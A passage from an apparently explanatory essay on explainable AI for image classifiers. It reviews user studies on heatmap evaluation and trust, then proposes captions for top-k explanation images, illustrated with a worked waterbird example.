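The other approach scores a heatmap by its overlap with the object annotators outlined. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between these scores and people's confidence in the predictions, and Nguyen and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.22 with accuracy. Both tested only overlap scores, so their results don't apply to the insertion and deletion tests.

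Explanations don't necessarily work just because people like them. In a study by Kim and colleagues, explanations hardly helped participants spot errors. Participants still said that, on average, a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

### A caption that states the claim

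A few words may be the most useful addition to a top-k picture of a photo. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (Dorsch and Moll, 2024) reviews experiments in which people predicted someone's income from details such as age and education. In one, a sentence giving the model's confidence did more than a chart of feature contributions to help people decide when to rely on the model, although neither made their own predictions significantly more accurate. In another, accuracy improved when people saw how changing a detail would change the model's confidence. In a third, if-then rules improved people's accuracy more than LIME's weighted features did. Such rules describe in words which features are sufficient for the prediction.

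These experiments used tables more than photos, so they support stating the claim without proving that captions will have the same effect on images. Besides the claim, k and the score reached, a caption should say what the picture hides. The record of segmentation and filler can go below it. For the waterbird's cut-out of the head and the lake, it might read:

"The head and the lake, 2 of the photo's 4 regions, are enough for 'waterbird'. With the rest masked, they score 0.85, above the threshold of 0.63 and the full photo's score of 0.70. The masked regions are the wing, which could replace the head, and the branch, which counts against 'waterbird'. The picture shows where the evidence is, but not whether the classifier used colour, texture or shape."

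One way to check whether readers have understood this is to ask what would happen to the full photo's score if only the head were masked. It would stay at 0.70, because the wing would still be visible. A reader who saw the cut-out without the caption would have no reason to expect that.
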